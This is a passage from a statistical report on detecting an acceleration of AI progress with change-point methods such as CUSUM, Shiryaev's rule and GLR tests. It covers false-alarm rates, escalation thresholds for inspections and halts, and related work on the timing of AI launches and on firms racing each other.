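Better measurement shortens the delay far more than a lower threshold does. With noise of 1 and one false alarm every ten years, a monitor has a detection delay of 6.4 months. Accepting a false alarm every three years cuts the delay to 4.3 months, while halving the noise cuts it to 2.3 months without adding false alarms. To reach 2.3 months by lowering the threshold alone, the monitor would have to accept a false alarm about every nine months. With the noise halved, allowing one false alarm a century still gives a shorter delay than allowing one every three years at the original noise.

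To halve the noise, a monitor has to average four independent readings a month instead of relying on one. All four must measure the same month, for instance by using different tests that don't share the same errors. Averaging over four successive months doesn't help, because CUSUM already adds up successive months and waiting for more of them adds to the delay the monitor is meant to reduce. The extra readings cost money and require access, but collecting them doesn't delay anyone's research.

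The simple logarithmic law gives a poor estimate of the actual delay. For one false alarm in ten years, it gives $\log 120 / 0.5 = 9.6$ months, but the true delay is 6.4. It is also about three months too high for one false alarm in three years and for one in 100 years. With noise of 2, it gives 38 months, but the true delay is 16. The law is much better at estimating how the delay changes with the false alarm rate. It predicts that going from one false alarm a decade to one a century adds 4.6 months, and the true increase is 4.4.

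Siegmund's formula shows what is missing. When false alarms are rare it simplifies to

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log(\gamma D) - 1}{D}.$$

The extra $D$ inside the logarithm and the −1 become negligible when $\gamma$ is extremely large, which is the case the theorems describe. For a regulator thinking in decades, they shorten the calculated delay by a third. At one false alarm every ten years, the corrected formula gives a delay of 6.2 months.

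The error matters most to someone who sets the threshold from the theory. A monitor who wants one false alarm every ten years and uses the guaranteed value, $h = \log 120 \approx 4.8$, will get one about every 63 years. The delay will be 9.9 months, three and a half months longer than necessary.

### Three thresholds on one total

Nothing obliges a monitor to have a single threshold. Closer inspection does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false, and a halt does a great deal, so it makes sense to require less evidence for the inspection. One CUSUM total can serve a whole ladder of responses:

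| Response | Threshold | One false alarm in | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | 1.93 | 3 years | 4.3 months |
| Mandatory wait before the next model | 3.01 | 10 years | 6.4 months |
| Halt | 5.24 | 100 years | 10.8 months |

These frequencies are only illustrations, and choosing them properly requires judging how bad each kind of error is. The frequencies determine the delays. After a real doubling of the pace, inspectors would have about two months on average before the mandatory wait began, and the halt would come more than four months after that. In the invented data, the total passes 1.93 in July, three months after the change point. If the readings from September onward were exactly average for the accelerated regime, the wait would begin in September and the halt would come the following February.

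If acceleration is rare, inspectors should expect most early inspections to be false alarms. When nothing has changed, about one in three inspections will escalate to the mandatory wait, and about one in ten of those waits will escalate to the halt. If inspectors collect new measurements at a laboratory while the total is between 1.93 and 3.01, they raise the information rate when it is most useful, and later decisions come sooner or with fewer errors.

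The ladder also needs a rule for de-escalating. One option is to end the response when the total returns to zero. In the normal regime the total falls by about half a unit a month, so a false alarm at the lowest threshold would take roughly half a year to clear. That delay is tolerable for an inspection but would be a heavy burden for a mandatory wait, so a law would probably need a separate procedure for lifting the wait.

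The ladder adds no false alarms beyond those at its lowest threshold, because the total has to pass 1.93 before it can reach 3.01 or 5.24. Separate indicators can add false alarms, because each has its own total.

### Ten indicators at once

Suppose a monitor tracks ten independent indicators, each with a CUSUM that raises a false alarm once in ten years. When nothing has changed, the frequencies add up:

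$$\frac{1}{E_\infty[\tau]} \approx \frac{1}{120} + \dots + \frac{1}{120} = \frac{10}{120} \text{ per month},$$

which is one false alarm a year. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use the same sum for a pair of charts, one that watches for a rise and one for a fall. The SAS tables bear it out: at a threshold of 3 a single chart runs for 117.6 readings between false alarms, and the pair for 58.8.

To get back to one false alarm in ten years overall, the monitor has to raise each indicator's threshold until that indicator gives only one false alarm in 100 years. If the acceleration shows up in just one of the ten indicators, the average delay rises from 6.4 months to 10.8. A government that adds indicators therefore reacts more slowly to each one, unless it accepts more false alarms.

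If the acceleration affects all ten indicators at once, the monitor can detect it much sooner by adding their log-likelihood ratios into one CUSUM total. This raises the information rate tenfold, to 5 per month. With one false alarm in ten years, the alarm then comes after little more than a month.

But the combined total is bad at detecting an acceleration that shows in only one indicator. That indicator adds 0.5 a month on average while the nine others together subtract 4.5, so the total stays near zero. A monitor who isn't sure how many indicators would speed up needs both the combined total and the separate totals, and has to divide the permitted false alarms between them.

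These calculations assume that the ten indicators have independent noise. Ten benchmarks run on the same few AI models would share much of their noise, since one unusually strong model would raise all the scores together. If the noise were identical in all ten, their false alarms would coincide and still occur only once in ten years, but combining the indicators would be no better than watching one, so the delay would stay at 6.4 months.

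## Shiryaev's rule and the cost of waiting

A monitor who uses CUSUM has to decide how often false alarms may occur. Albert Shiryaev's version of the problem makes escalation a question of optimal stopping. The monitor works out the threshold from two judgements: how likely an acceleration is, and how bad a false alarm would be compared with a month of delay.

### Solving a stopping problem backwards

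Anyone deciding when to stop must compare the value of stopping now with the value of continuing and choosing well later. The value of continuing depends on those later choices, so the calculation, called backward induction, starts at the last step and works back.

Suppose a player may roll a die up to three times and wins, in dollars, the number showing when they stop. The third roll is worth \$3.50 on average, so on the second roll the player should keep a 4, 5 or 6 and otherwise roll again. That makes the game worth \$4.25 on average with two rolls left, so on the first roll the player should keep only a 5 or 6. The whole game is then worth \$4.67 on average. The player should be more selective on the first roll than on the second because more chances to do better remain.

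The general form of this reasoning is the **Bellman equation**, in which the value of any position is either the value of stopping there or the average value of the next position, whichever is better. Monitoring has no last step, so the usual method is to solve the problem with a deadline, then keep extending the deadline until the answer stops changing.

### The probability that the change has happened

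Shiryaev's monitor needs three inputs. The first is $\rho$, the chance that the acceleration begins in any given month if it has not begun already. The second is $C_F$, the cost of a false alarm, and the third is $C_D$, the cost of each month of delay after a real change. The aim is to minimise

$$C_F \cdot P(\text{false alarm}) + C_D \cdot E[\text{months of delay}].$$

In the example, let $\rho$ be 2%, so the acceleration is on average about four years away. Let $C_F$ be 24 months of delay, so the monitor considers a false alarm as bad as missing a real acceleration for that long.

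Let $p$ be the probability, given all the readings so far, that the acceleration has begun. Each month the monitor updates it in two steps. The first allows for the chance that the change has just happened, and the second applies Bayes' rule to the new reading $x$:

$$\tilde p = p + (1-p)\rho, \qquad p' = \frac{\tilde p\, e^{\ell(x)}}{\tilde p\, e^{\ell(x)} + 1 - \tilde p}.$$

If $p$ starts at zero in January, the eight months of invented data raise it to 2% in April, 9% in May and June, 34% in July and 49% in August. At the end of August, four months after the pace doubled, the monitor's probability that anything has changed is about one half.

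Veeravalli and Banerjee give the Bellman equation for this problem. If $V(p)$ is the lowest expected cost from here on,

$$V(p) = \min\bigl\{\,C_F(1-p),\;\; C_D\,p + E[V(p')]\,\bigr\}.$$

The first term is the expected cost of escalating now, which is wrong with probability $1-p$. The second is the cost of waiting a month and then continuing optimally.

Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to escalate the first time $p$ reaches a fixed threshold. The cost of escalating, plotted against $p$, is a straight line that falls to zero at $p = 1$. The cost of waiting is a concave curve, because any fixed plan has an expected cost that is linear in $p$, and taking the lowest of many straight lines at each $p$ gives a concave curve. Waiting costs less than escalating at $p = 0$ and more at $p = 1$, so the curve starts below the line and ends above it. A concave curve that does this crosses the line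 exactly once, at the threshold.

The probability $p$ is therefore all the monitor needs to know about past readings. Two sets of readings that give the same $p$ call for the same decision, even if one contains a dramatic month and the other a slow climb.

### Looking one month ahead, and further

A simple way to look for the threshold is to compare escalating now with escalating next month whatever the next reading turns out to be. Waiting costs $C_D$ if the acceleration has begun. It saves $C_F$ only if the acceleration has not begun but does so within the month. Escalating now is the better of the two when

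$$C_D\,p \;\geq\; C_F\,\rho\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} \;\geq\; \frac{\rho\, C_F}{C_D} = 0.02 \times 24 = 0.48,$$

or when $p$ is at least 0.32.

On the invented data, a monitor who used this figure would escalate in July, with a 66% chance of being wrong. The comparison sets the threshold too low because it assumes that the monitor will escalate next month whatever the next reading is. A real monitor could see a reading of 0.5 next month and decide to wait longer. Waiting beats escalating below 0.32 even without that option, and the option may make waiting worthwhile above 0.32 too, so 0.32 is only a lower bound on the true threshold.

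By backward induction, a monitor who may wait at most one more month has a threshold of 0.32. The threshold rises to 0.38 with at most two more months, and it keeps rising as the maximum wait gets longer.

To find where it ends up, it is easiest to start with a monitor who receives data continuously. Ekström and Vaicenavicius (2017), in *Monotonicity and robustness in Wiener disorder detection*, set out the equation for that case. In the notation used here, with $D$ for the information rate, the lowest expected cost below the threshold satisfies

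$$D\,p^2(1-p)^2\,V''(p) + \rho\,(1-p)\,V'(p) + C_D\,p = 0.$$

The first term represents what the monitor learns from the data, the second the growing chance that the change has come, and the third the cost of delay. At the threshold, the curve $V$ must meet the line $C_F(1-p)$ with the same slope. Solving the equation numerically for the example gives a threshold of 0.89. A monitor with monthly readings can't react between them, so waiting is worth a little less and the threshold is lower, about 0.82 after the standard correction.

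The true threshold is therefore odds of about 4.6 to 1 in favour of acceleration, far above the one-month figure of roughly 1 to 2. If the readings from September onward were exactly average for the accelerated regime, $p$ would be 63% in September and 74% in October. The alarm would come in November, two months later than the alarm from a CUSUM set to give one false alarm in ten years.

About 11% of the rule's alarms would be false, fewer than the 18% one might expect from a threshold of 0.82, because $p$ usually jumps past the threshold.

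### How the threshold moves

Only the ratio of $C_F$ to $C_D$ affects the decision. The threshold in the example falls to about 0.6 if a false alarm is as bad as 12 months of delay, and rises to about 0.92 if it is as bad as 48 months.

Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated this tradeoff with a shift as large as the noise and a 1% chance of change per reading. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 cut the probability of a false alarm from 12% to 6% and added 1.9 readings to the average delay. With monthly readings, the higher threshold is worth using only if a false alarm is worse than about 31 months of delay.

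A regulator who is reluctant to weigh false alarms against delay can instead set a permitted probability of a false alarm. Stopping when $p$ reaches $1-\alpha$ guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$. But choosing a probability still implicitly chooses a relative weight for false alarms and delay, because Shiryaev's solution works by finding the weight for which the best rule has exactly the permitted probability. The same is true of CUSUM. With a 2% monthly chance of acceleration, a monitor who thought a false alarm as bad as a year of delay would choose to allow roughly one false alarm in ten years.

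Noisier data lower the threshold. Doubling the noise takes it from 0.82 to just under 0.6, and halving the noise raises it above 0.9. A monitor waits in order to learn, and with noisier data it learns more slowly while the penalty for delay accumulates at the same rate. If the readings carry no information at all, looking one month ahead is exactly right. The monitor would then ignore the data and escalate in month 20, when the passage of time alone has taken $p$ past 0.32.

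A higher monthly chance of change, $\rho$, raises the threshold slightly, because a monitor who waits a little is more likely to find that the change has arrived in the meantime. It also raises $p$ every month, and by much more, so the alarm comes sooner.

Ekström and Vaicenavicius also proved that the lowest achievable cost rises with the noise and the cost of delay, and falls as the size of the shift increases. They argue that clean data can never leave a monitor worse off, because the monitor could always add noise to it. The lowest achievable cost also falls when the change is more likely to come soon, at least if its size is known, because a monitor who expects an imminent change runs less risk of escalating for nothing.

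This assumes that each month of delay does the same harm, but after a takeoff, later months would probably do more harm than earlier ones.

### Averages for something that happens once

A critic might object to the mean time between false alarms because AI takeoff, if it comes, will come only once. A government can't average over many takeoffs the way a factory can average over thousands of machine faults. Xie and colleagues do explain the false-alarm rate in terms of repetition, as how often false alarms would occur if the monitor restarted the procedure after each one.

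The objection is weaker than it looks for false alarms. A takeoff may happen only once, but the normal regime can last for many years, and a monitor who restarts after each false alarm would go through several cycles. The time to a false alarm also roughly follows an exponential distribution, so its average gives the probability of a false alarm within a single period, even if the rule is never run again.

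Doctors and engineers face the same difficulty. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) studies heart-attack patients, each of whom has only one hospital stay. Its rule ran for about 180 measurements on average before a false alarm, which implies a 28% chance of one within the first 60. Among patients who survived, 39% had an alarm in that time. The study concludes that survivors' potassium levels also change, though less than those of patients who died. The excess could equally mean that normal readings vary more than the model allowed, in which case any probability calculated from the average would be too low. In manufacturing, *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) studies production runs that end after a fixed number of inspections. The ordinary average number of inspections before an alarm is not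 well defined for such runs, so the study uses a truncated average, which treats a run without an alarm as if the alarm had come one inspection after the last.

The objection has more force on another point. Someone deciding whether to act on an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real, and they can't work that out from the mean time between false alarms alone. For the CUSUM that averages one false alarm in ten years, the chance that the first alarm comes before any acceleration is about 60% if the monthly chance of acceleration is 0.5%, about 30% if it is 2%, and about 14% if it is 5%.

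Shiryaev's approach assigns a probability to this one acceleration and minimises the expected cost of this one decision, without assuming that the decision will be repeated. But the monitor must choose a prior, and people who disagree about AI will choose different ones. The table applies three priors to the same invented data, again assuming that every reading after August equals the accelerated average.

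| Monthly chance of acceleration | Average wait for it | $p$ at the end of August | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17 years | 19% | 0.78 | February |
| 2% | 4 years | 49% | 0.82 | November |
| 5% | 20 months | 74% | 0.85 | October |

In August the three monitors disagree badly. A laboratory that starts with the first prior and a regulator that starts with the third could each accuse the other of ignoring the evidence, although both have handled it correctly. Yet a tenfold difference in the prior moves the alarm by only four months. The prior works like a head start in the log-odds, which accelerated readings then raise by about 0.5 a month. A formula from Veeravalli and Banerjee points the same way. When permitted false alarms are very rare, the average delay is roughly

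$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D + |\log(1-\rho)|},$$

and in the example the data contribute 0.5 to the denominator and the prior only 0.02. With weaker data the dispute over the prior would last longer. Doubling the noise would cut the data's contribution to 0.125 a month, and the same head start would be worth well over a year.

The form of the prior can be challenged as well as its size. Xie and colleagues explain that theorists usually assume a constant monthly chance because it keeps the mathematics simple and is memoryless, meaning that a long quiet period doesn't affect the chance of a change next month. Neither reason has much to do with AI, where the chance of acceleration ought to rise over time if AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research. Ekström and Vaicenavicius allow for a rising chance in their general model, citing machine parts that fail more often as they age. The best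 threshold may then change from month to month.

A constant chance also implies that the acceleration is certain to come eventually, which people who expect bottlenecks to hold would deny. Suppose a monitor thinks it equally likely that an acceleration will never come and that it has a 2% chance of arriving each month. The overall monthly chance then starts at 1% and falls below 0.5% after five years without an acceleration, because its absence is evidence that it will never come.

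A regulator could reasonably use both approaches. CUSUM needs no prior, and Xie and colleagues note that it is nearly optimal even by Shiryaev's standard when false alarms must be rare and the monthly chance of change is small. If the CUSUM threshold is published, a company and its regulator can both check it. Officials can then use their own priors to estimate how likely a given alarm is to be real, and to judge whether the threshold reflects a cost ratio they would defend in public.

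### Bostrom on when to launch

Economists and philosophers have also applied optimal stopping to AI directly, though mostly to different decisions. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) analyses when to launch a superintelligent system, given that waiting makes the launch safer but people die in the meantime. Its basic model maximises the expected remaining years of life of people alive today. It assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch, a figure based on the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If the choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone were above 97%.

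When waiting is possible, let $p_0$ be the risk of catastrophe from an immediate launch, $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces it, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best launch time is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\log\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1},$$

or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, 3.9 years if by 50%, and 1.7 years if by 90%. If it reduces the risk by only 1% a year, the model recommends launching at once, since waiting achieves too little. In a later version, safety research speeds up once the system exists and researchers can study it. That often favours getting there quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

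These results depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people now alive and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. He notes his earlier finding that even very long delays could be worthwhile from an impersonal point of view if they reduced the risk of extinction.

In the basic model, the risk follows a known curve, so there is nothing to detect and the decision-maker could set the launch date today. One extension comes closer to Shiryaev's problem. The system's initial risk is one of seven values between 1% and 99%, the decision-maker doesn't know which, and noisy safety tests provide evidence about it. Bostrom updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each test and solves the problem by backward induction in steps of about 18 days. The best policy is to launch early if the tests keep going well and late if they don't. But the initial risk is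 fixed, and the risk declines from there on a known schedule. The decision-maker is therefore learning about a hidden quantity that never suddenly changes, which is closer to Wald's problem than to Shiryaev's.

Stopping also has opposite effects in the two problems. Bostrom's decision-maker stops waiting in order to launch, so waiting is the cautious choice. When a monitor of AI acceleration waits, development continues, and stopping triggers the stronger response. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire is still useful for setting $C_F$, the cost of a false alarm. The list includes the credibility lost when a pause comes too early, which belongs in $C_F$ along with the lost research time.

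### Rival firms that would rather stop second

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two competing firms stop developing a dangerous technology. Each firm maximises its own discounted profits. The risk of a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits rises as the leading technology advances. A firm that stops can't restart, and the risk disappears only when both have stopped.

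If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, competing firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival's technology would stay frozen. At that upper limit, the proportional gain in profit from a little more development equals the risk of disaster. With one set of the paper's example values, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of development time, while the upper limit for rivals is about 3.5, where the risk is nearly twice as high.

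The outcome can be much worse if news of a stop arrives late. A firm that stops first falls behind while its unaware rival continues, so each would rather stop second. If news is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster. In the paper's numerical example, this requires an extreme lag of 15 times the average time to disaster. The danger is greater when each firm suspects that the other might never stop, and if that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

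Faster news does not always help these firms. In the same example, if each of two firms thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, slow news allows an equilibrium in which willing firms stop together. With somewhat faster news, that equilibrium disappears, because each firm has an incentive to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. With still faster news, it becomes worthwhile to stop first. Better information can therefore raise the expected loss among rivals, though it never does for Shiryaev's single monitor, so a scheme that lets laboratories watch each other needs a different analysis from one that informs a regulator.

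In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm may learn late that its rival has stopped, but it never gets a false alarm. Both firms also know exactly how the risk depends on the technology, so neither has to judge from noisy readings whether the risk has gone up.

Much the same is true of the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), in which a regulator promises both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on how far development may fall behind schedule. The regulator has to make both promises before knowing how productive safety research will be. In Gan's main scenario, the final model would carry about 57 times the risk the ceiling allows if no new safety work were done. Meeting the ceiling would take at least 17 months devoted entirely to safety research, out of the 30 months the limit allows in total. One policy that keeps both promises leaves an 8% chance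 of catastrophe, compared with 75% if development runs at full speed.

According to Gan, a regulator enforcing limits on computing power would have to observe how a company divides its computing between customers, safety and new capabilities. To enforce the ceiling, it would have to observe the monthly risk, as assessed by third parties. The model takes that assessment as given, but the assessors would have to infer the risk from indirect and noisy evidence, and decide how sure to be before telling a company to slow down.

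## When the size, shape and cause of the change are unknown

Wald's, Page's and Shiryaev's rules assume that the monitor knows the normal pace, knows how fast progress would be after an acceleration, and gets readings with independent errors. Someone monitoring AI progress couldn't be sure of any of this. Statisticians have found ways to do without each assumption, but these usually take longer to detect a change.

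### An acceleration of unknown size

A CUSUM compares the normal pace with one particular accelerated pace, which in the example is 2 units a month. The true pace after the change might be something else. With one false alarm every ten years, Siegmund's formula gives these average delays in months:

| True pace after the change | CUSUM designed for a pace of 2 | CUSUM designed for the true pace |
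|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

A wrong guess about the new pace adds surprisingly little delay here. At a pace of 1.5, the total has no upward drift and reaches the threshold through noise alone, yet the CUSUM designed for a doubling is only about a month slower than one designed for 1.5. The added delay grows when false alarms must be rarer. With one false alarm per century, the CUSUM designed for a doubling takes nearly 14 years to detect a pace of 1.25, compared with about seven years for one designed for that pace.

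A monitor who doesn't want to guess can use the **generalised likelihood ratio** (GLR), which tries every possible size and keeps the one that fits best. Bartroff and Tartakovsky trace tests of this kind to work by Gideon Schwarz in 1962, which Gary Lorden later refined. For a rise of $\delta$ above the normal pace of 1, a reading $x$ has a log-likelihood ratio of $\delta(x-1) - \delta^2/2$. Choosing the best $\delta$ as well as the best starting month gives

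$$G_n = \max_{k<n}\; \frac{\bigl[\max\bigl(0,\; \sum_{i=k+1}^{n}(x_i - 1)\bigr)\bigr]^2}{2(n-k)}.$$

In the invented data, the readings from May to August exceed the normal pace by 4.7 units in total, so the GLR statistic is $4.7^2/8 \approx 2.8$, compared with a CUSUM total of 2.7. The best-fitting pace is 2.2. Because the GLR fits the size of the change to the data, normal noise produces high values more often, and the threshold for one false alarm in ten years has to rise from about 3 to nearly 4. The average delay in detecting a doubling then rises from 6.4 months to about 7.

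The extra delay from not knowing the size of the change can be larger. In a simulation in *E-detectors* (2022), the GLR rule was given only a range for a parameter's new value, 0.51 to 0.99. Its worst average delay was 123.7 readings, compared with 91.3 for a CUSUM given the true value.

A **mixture rule** averages over the possible sizes instead of picking one. Suppose the monitor gives equal weight to paces of 1.5, 2 and 3. The readings from May to August are 6.4, 14.9 and 4.1 times as probable under those paces as under the normal one. The average is 8.4, and its logarithm is 2.1. This is like a gambler splitting each dollar between three fair bets. The combined bet is also fair, so a threshold of $h$ still guarantees an average of at least $e^h$ months between false alarms. The same threshold doesn't guarantee this for the GLR. The mixture total can be at most $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ below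 that of a CUSUM designed for the true pace, which is about two months' evidence after a doubling.

Xie and colleagues point out in their survey that a monitor generally can't update either statistic from its value last month alone, and has to go back over the old readings. That matters for a sensor that takes thousands of readings a second, but hardly for monthly data. For fast data, *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) proposes an ordinary CUSUM that estimates the new pace from a window of readings just before the current one. Just after a change, most of that window still dates from before it, so *Quickest change detection with unknown parameters* (Jarboui and Perchet, 2021) calls the length of such a window "an irreducible delay".

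### A normal pace learned from few readings

All of these rules take the normal pace as known. Xie, Moustakides and Xie note that the error in estimating that pace is negligible with enough historical data. A factory may have millions of past measurements, but a monthly AI index has a few dozen.

Suppose the monitor estimates the normal pace by averaging 12 monthly readings, which gives a standard error of $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$, and then runs the CUSUM meant to raise one false alarm every ten years. Ordinary months will look fast if the estimate is too low, and an acceleration will look smaller than it is if the estimate is too high.

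| Months of past readings | Error in the normal pace | One false alarm in | Delay after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.29 too low | 2.9 years | 4.5 months |
| 12 | 0.29 too high | 48 years | 10.5 months |
| 48 | 0.14 too low | 5 years | 5.3 months |
| 48 | 0.14 too high | 21 years | 8.0 months |

These errors are one standard error in size, and about a third of estimates miss by more. The monitor cannot know which row applies, so a promise of "one false alarm in ten years" based on a year of data means very little. Adding older readings may not help, because the pace may have been different then, for instance if the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 changed it.

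The monitor could keep refining the estimate while watching for a change, but an early acceleration then becomes part of the baseline. For this reason, *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) tests its method with changes after 50 and after 300 readings. The paper treats 50 as early, but 50 monthly readings would take more than four years to collect.

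*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) bounds the detection delay only if the change comes after the interval of plausible values for the normal pace has become narrower than the size of the change. If one false alarm in ten years is allowed, an ordinary confidence interval at the matching level needs about 28 monthly readings to become less than 1 unit wide. The method needs an interval that stays valid however often the monitor looks, and that interval takes longer to become this narrow.

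Shiryaev's approach also gets harder when the monitor has to learn both regimes. Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that the probability $p$ then no longer captures everything relevant in past readings, and that the exact best rule is generally too hard to compute. In 2010 Tze Leung Lai and Haipeng Xing proposed a workable substitute, which averages over possible values for both regimes and considers only recent months as candidates for the change point. Without that limit, there would be so many possible change points that the rule would raise too many false alarms. The rule is close to optimal when the monthly chance of a change is very small. Jarboui and Perchet suggest a simpler way to divide the data. They calculate how long the best rule would take to detect the change if both regimes were known, use about that many recent readings to estimate the new regime, and use the older ones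 to estimate the normal one.

### Readings that depend on one another

If one strong model lifts several months' readings, those months provide less evidence than they seem to. Lai's 1998 extension of the logarithmic law to dependent readings shows how much less. For each month, the monitor works out how probable the new reading is *given all the earlier ones*, under each regime. If the average log-likelihood ratio calculated this way settles down to some value $I$ after the change, the shortest possible worst-case delay is close to

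$$\frac{\log \gamma}{I}$$

when false alarms are very rare, and Lai's generalised CUSUM comes close to achieving it.

Suppose half of each month's error carries over into the next month, while the standard deviation of a single reading stays at 1. With $\phi = 0.5$ for the carried-over share, the information rate is

$$I = \frac{\delta^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi} = 0.5 \times \frac{0.5}{1.5} \approx 0.17 \text{ per month},$$

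a third of its value for independent errors. A monitor who ignores the dependence does worse. The ordinary CUSUM counts the same lucky breakthrough several times, and a threshold meant to give one false alarm a decade gives roughly one a year.

Lai also proposed capping the probability of a false alarm at $\alpha$ in *any* stretch of $m$ months, which may suit governments better than a limit based on a long-run average. A threshold of $\log(2m/\alpha)$ is enough, or 5.5 for a 10% limit in any 12 months. That is very cautious, since with independent readings a threshold of 3 already gives about a 10% chance of a false alarm per year. Lai's theory also covers a mixture rule, so a monitor can allow for both dependent readings and an acceleration of unknown size, provided the normal regime is known.

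### A jump, a change of slope or a ramp

So far, this report has treated acceleration as a lasting change of slope, in which the index starts to climb by 2 units a month instead of 1. The break in 2024 after the arrival of reasoning models is a possible case. The index could also make a one-off jump and then resume its old rate of climb, as it might when a laboratory releases one exceptionally strong model. It is an open question whether the jump at Claude Mythos Preview was of this kind. In a gradual ramp, the pace itself keeps rising, as it would with a feedback loop in AI research.

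A jump in a single month can make CUSUM signal a lasting acceleration. If one month's gain is 5 units instead of 1, its log-likelihood ratio is 3.5, enough to take the total from zero past a threshold of 3. Capping each month's contribution at 2 prevents this. The cap barely slows detection of a lasting doubling in the monthly gain, because the total still climbs by an average of 0.47 a month instead of 0.5. The total falls again after a jump but keeps rising after a change of slope, so it takes a few more months of readings to tell them apart. Xie and colleagues note that Shewhart's single-reading rule is the best choice for catching a jump in the month it happens.

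A ramp provides little evidence at first and a great deal later. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, study changes that grow after they begin, such as a new wave of an epidemic, in which infections at first rise roughly exponentially. They replace the constant information rate with a function $g(n)$, the total evidence expected in the first $n$ readings after the change. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is close to the time at which $g(n)$ reaches $\log\gamma$. For a mean that starts at $\mu_0$ and grows at rate $\theta$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, this is roughly

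$$\frac{1}{2\theta}\,\log\!\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\mu_0^2}\,\log\gamma\right).$$

Suppose the pace of AI progress starts at 1 unit a month and doubles every seven months. After six months the pace is up by about 80%, but the expected evidence is only 0.7, compared with 3 six months after a sudden doubling. The expected evidence reaches $\log 120$, the threshold for one false alarm in ten years, between the tenth and eleventh months, when the pace has nearly tripled. Raising the threshold to allow one false alarm a century instead of one a decade then adds only about a month to the delay, whereas it adds more than four months when the pace doubles suddenly and stays there. A high threshold therefore adds little delay if the pace keeps rising, though progress is faster in each month of that delay.

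If the growth rate is unknown, a GLR rule that searches over growth rates and recent starting months still approaches the shortest possible delay. It has to keep old readings that a CUSUM would discard. Liang and colleagues give an example with readings of 1, 0 and 10. After two readings, the change most likely started at the second reading, but after three, the most likely start moves back to the first.

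A change can also fade, for instance if AI speeds up research until bottlenecks absorb the gain. Liang and colleagues' theory covers slow fading, but it does not apply when the information in the $n$th reading after the change shrinks as fast as $1/n$. The total evidence then grows so slowly that even a very patient monitor may not detect the change.

Fitting the wrong shape also gives the wrong date. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) describes data whose slope changes at times 400 and 600. An analyst who fits a single change of slope would place it at 500, where the slope doesn't change, even if the data had no noise. Someone using that date to investigate what a laboratory did differently would examine the wrong period.

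### Errors in levels and errors in gains

The speed of detection depends even more on the source of the noise. The example gives each month's *gain* an independent error, which suits progress that is itself irregular, where a lucky month raises the index permanently. If the noise came from measurement instead, each month's *level* would have its own error of 1 unit, perhaps because the benchmarks contained an unrepresentative set of questions, and that error would not carry over to the next month.

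Suppose the index has been climbing along a known line and the slope rises by 1. With independent errors in the levels, the index is on average 1 unit above the old line after one month, 2 after two and 3 after three, while the error in each reading remains 1. The expected evidence after $n$ months is

$$\frac{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + n^2}{2} = \frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{12} \approx \frac{n^3}{6}.$$

It is 2.5 after two months and 7 after three, so it passes $\log 120 \approx 4.8$ during the third month. With the same acceleration and the same size of monthly error, but with independent errors in the gains, the simple logarithmic law gives 9.6 months.

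Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, derive this cubic growth for sensors that track wear in machines such as aircraft engines. If $b$ is the threshold and $\Delta$ the extra slope relative to the noise, the delay is roughly $(6b/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$. They also warn against subtracting each level from the next and running a standard CUSUM on the gains. Subtraction doubles the variance of the noise. In the example, it would cut the information rate to 0.25 a month, and the simple law would then give a delay of 19 months instead of two or three. In their simulated engine data, a visible trend almost disappeared after subtraction.

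The normal slope is also easier to estimate from levels than from gains. Its standard error is 0.08 with twelve monthly levels whose errors are independent, compared with 0.29 with twelve independent gains.

But it is dangerous to assume that the noise is measurement error in the levels when progress itself is irregular. If the index starts on its old line and the pace stays normal, irregular gains have about a 10% chance of producing evidence above $\log 120$ over the next four months, compared with less than one in 5,000 for pure measurement error. A monitor who used the wrong noise model to promise detection of an acceleration within three months would soon raise a false alarm.

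Past data can help settle which model is right. If the errors are in the levels, a small gain tends to follow an unusually large one, and successive gains have a correlation of −0.5. If progress itself is irregular, successive gains are uncorrelated. A real index probably has both kinds of error. The evidence would then build up quickly for the first few months and more steadily after that, so the three-month figure is best taken as a lower limit.

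### Which cause, and which indicators

Even when an alarm is correct, it may not be clear how to respond. If a laboratory has simply bought more computing power, progress may settle at a higher pace. If AI systems are doing the extra research, their successors may raise the pace further. A one-time improvement in training methods is a third possible cause, and each cause calls for a different response.

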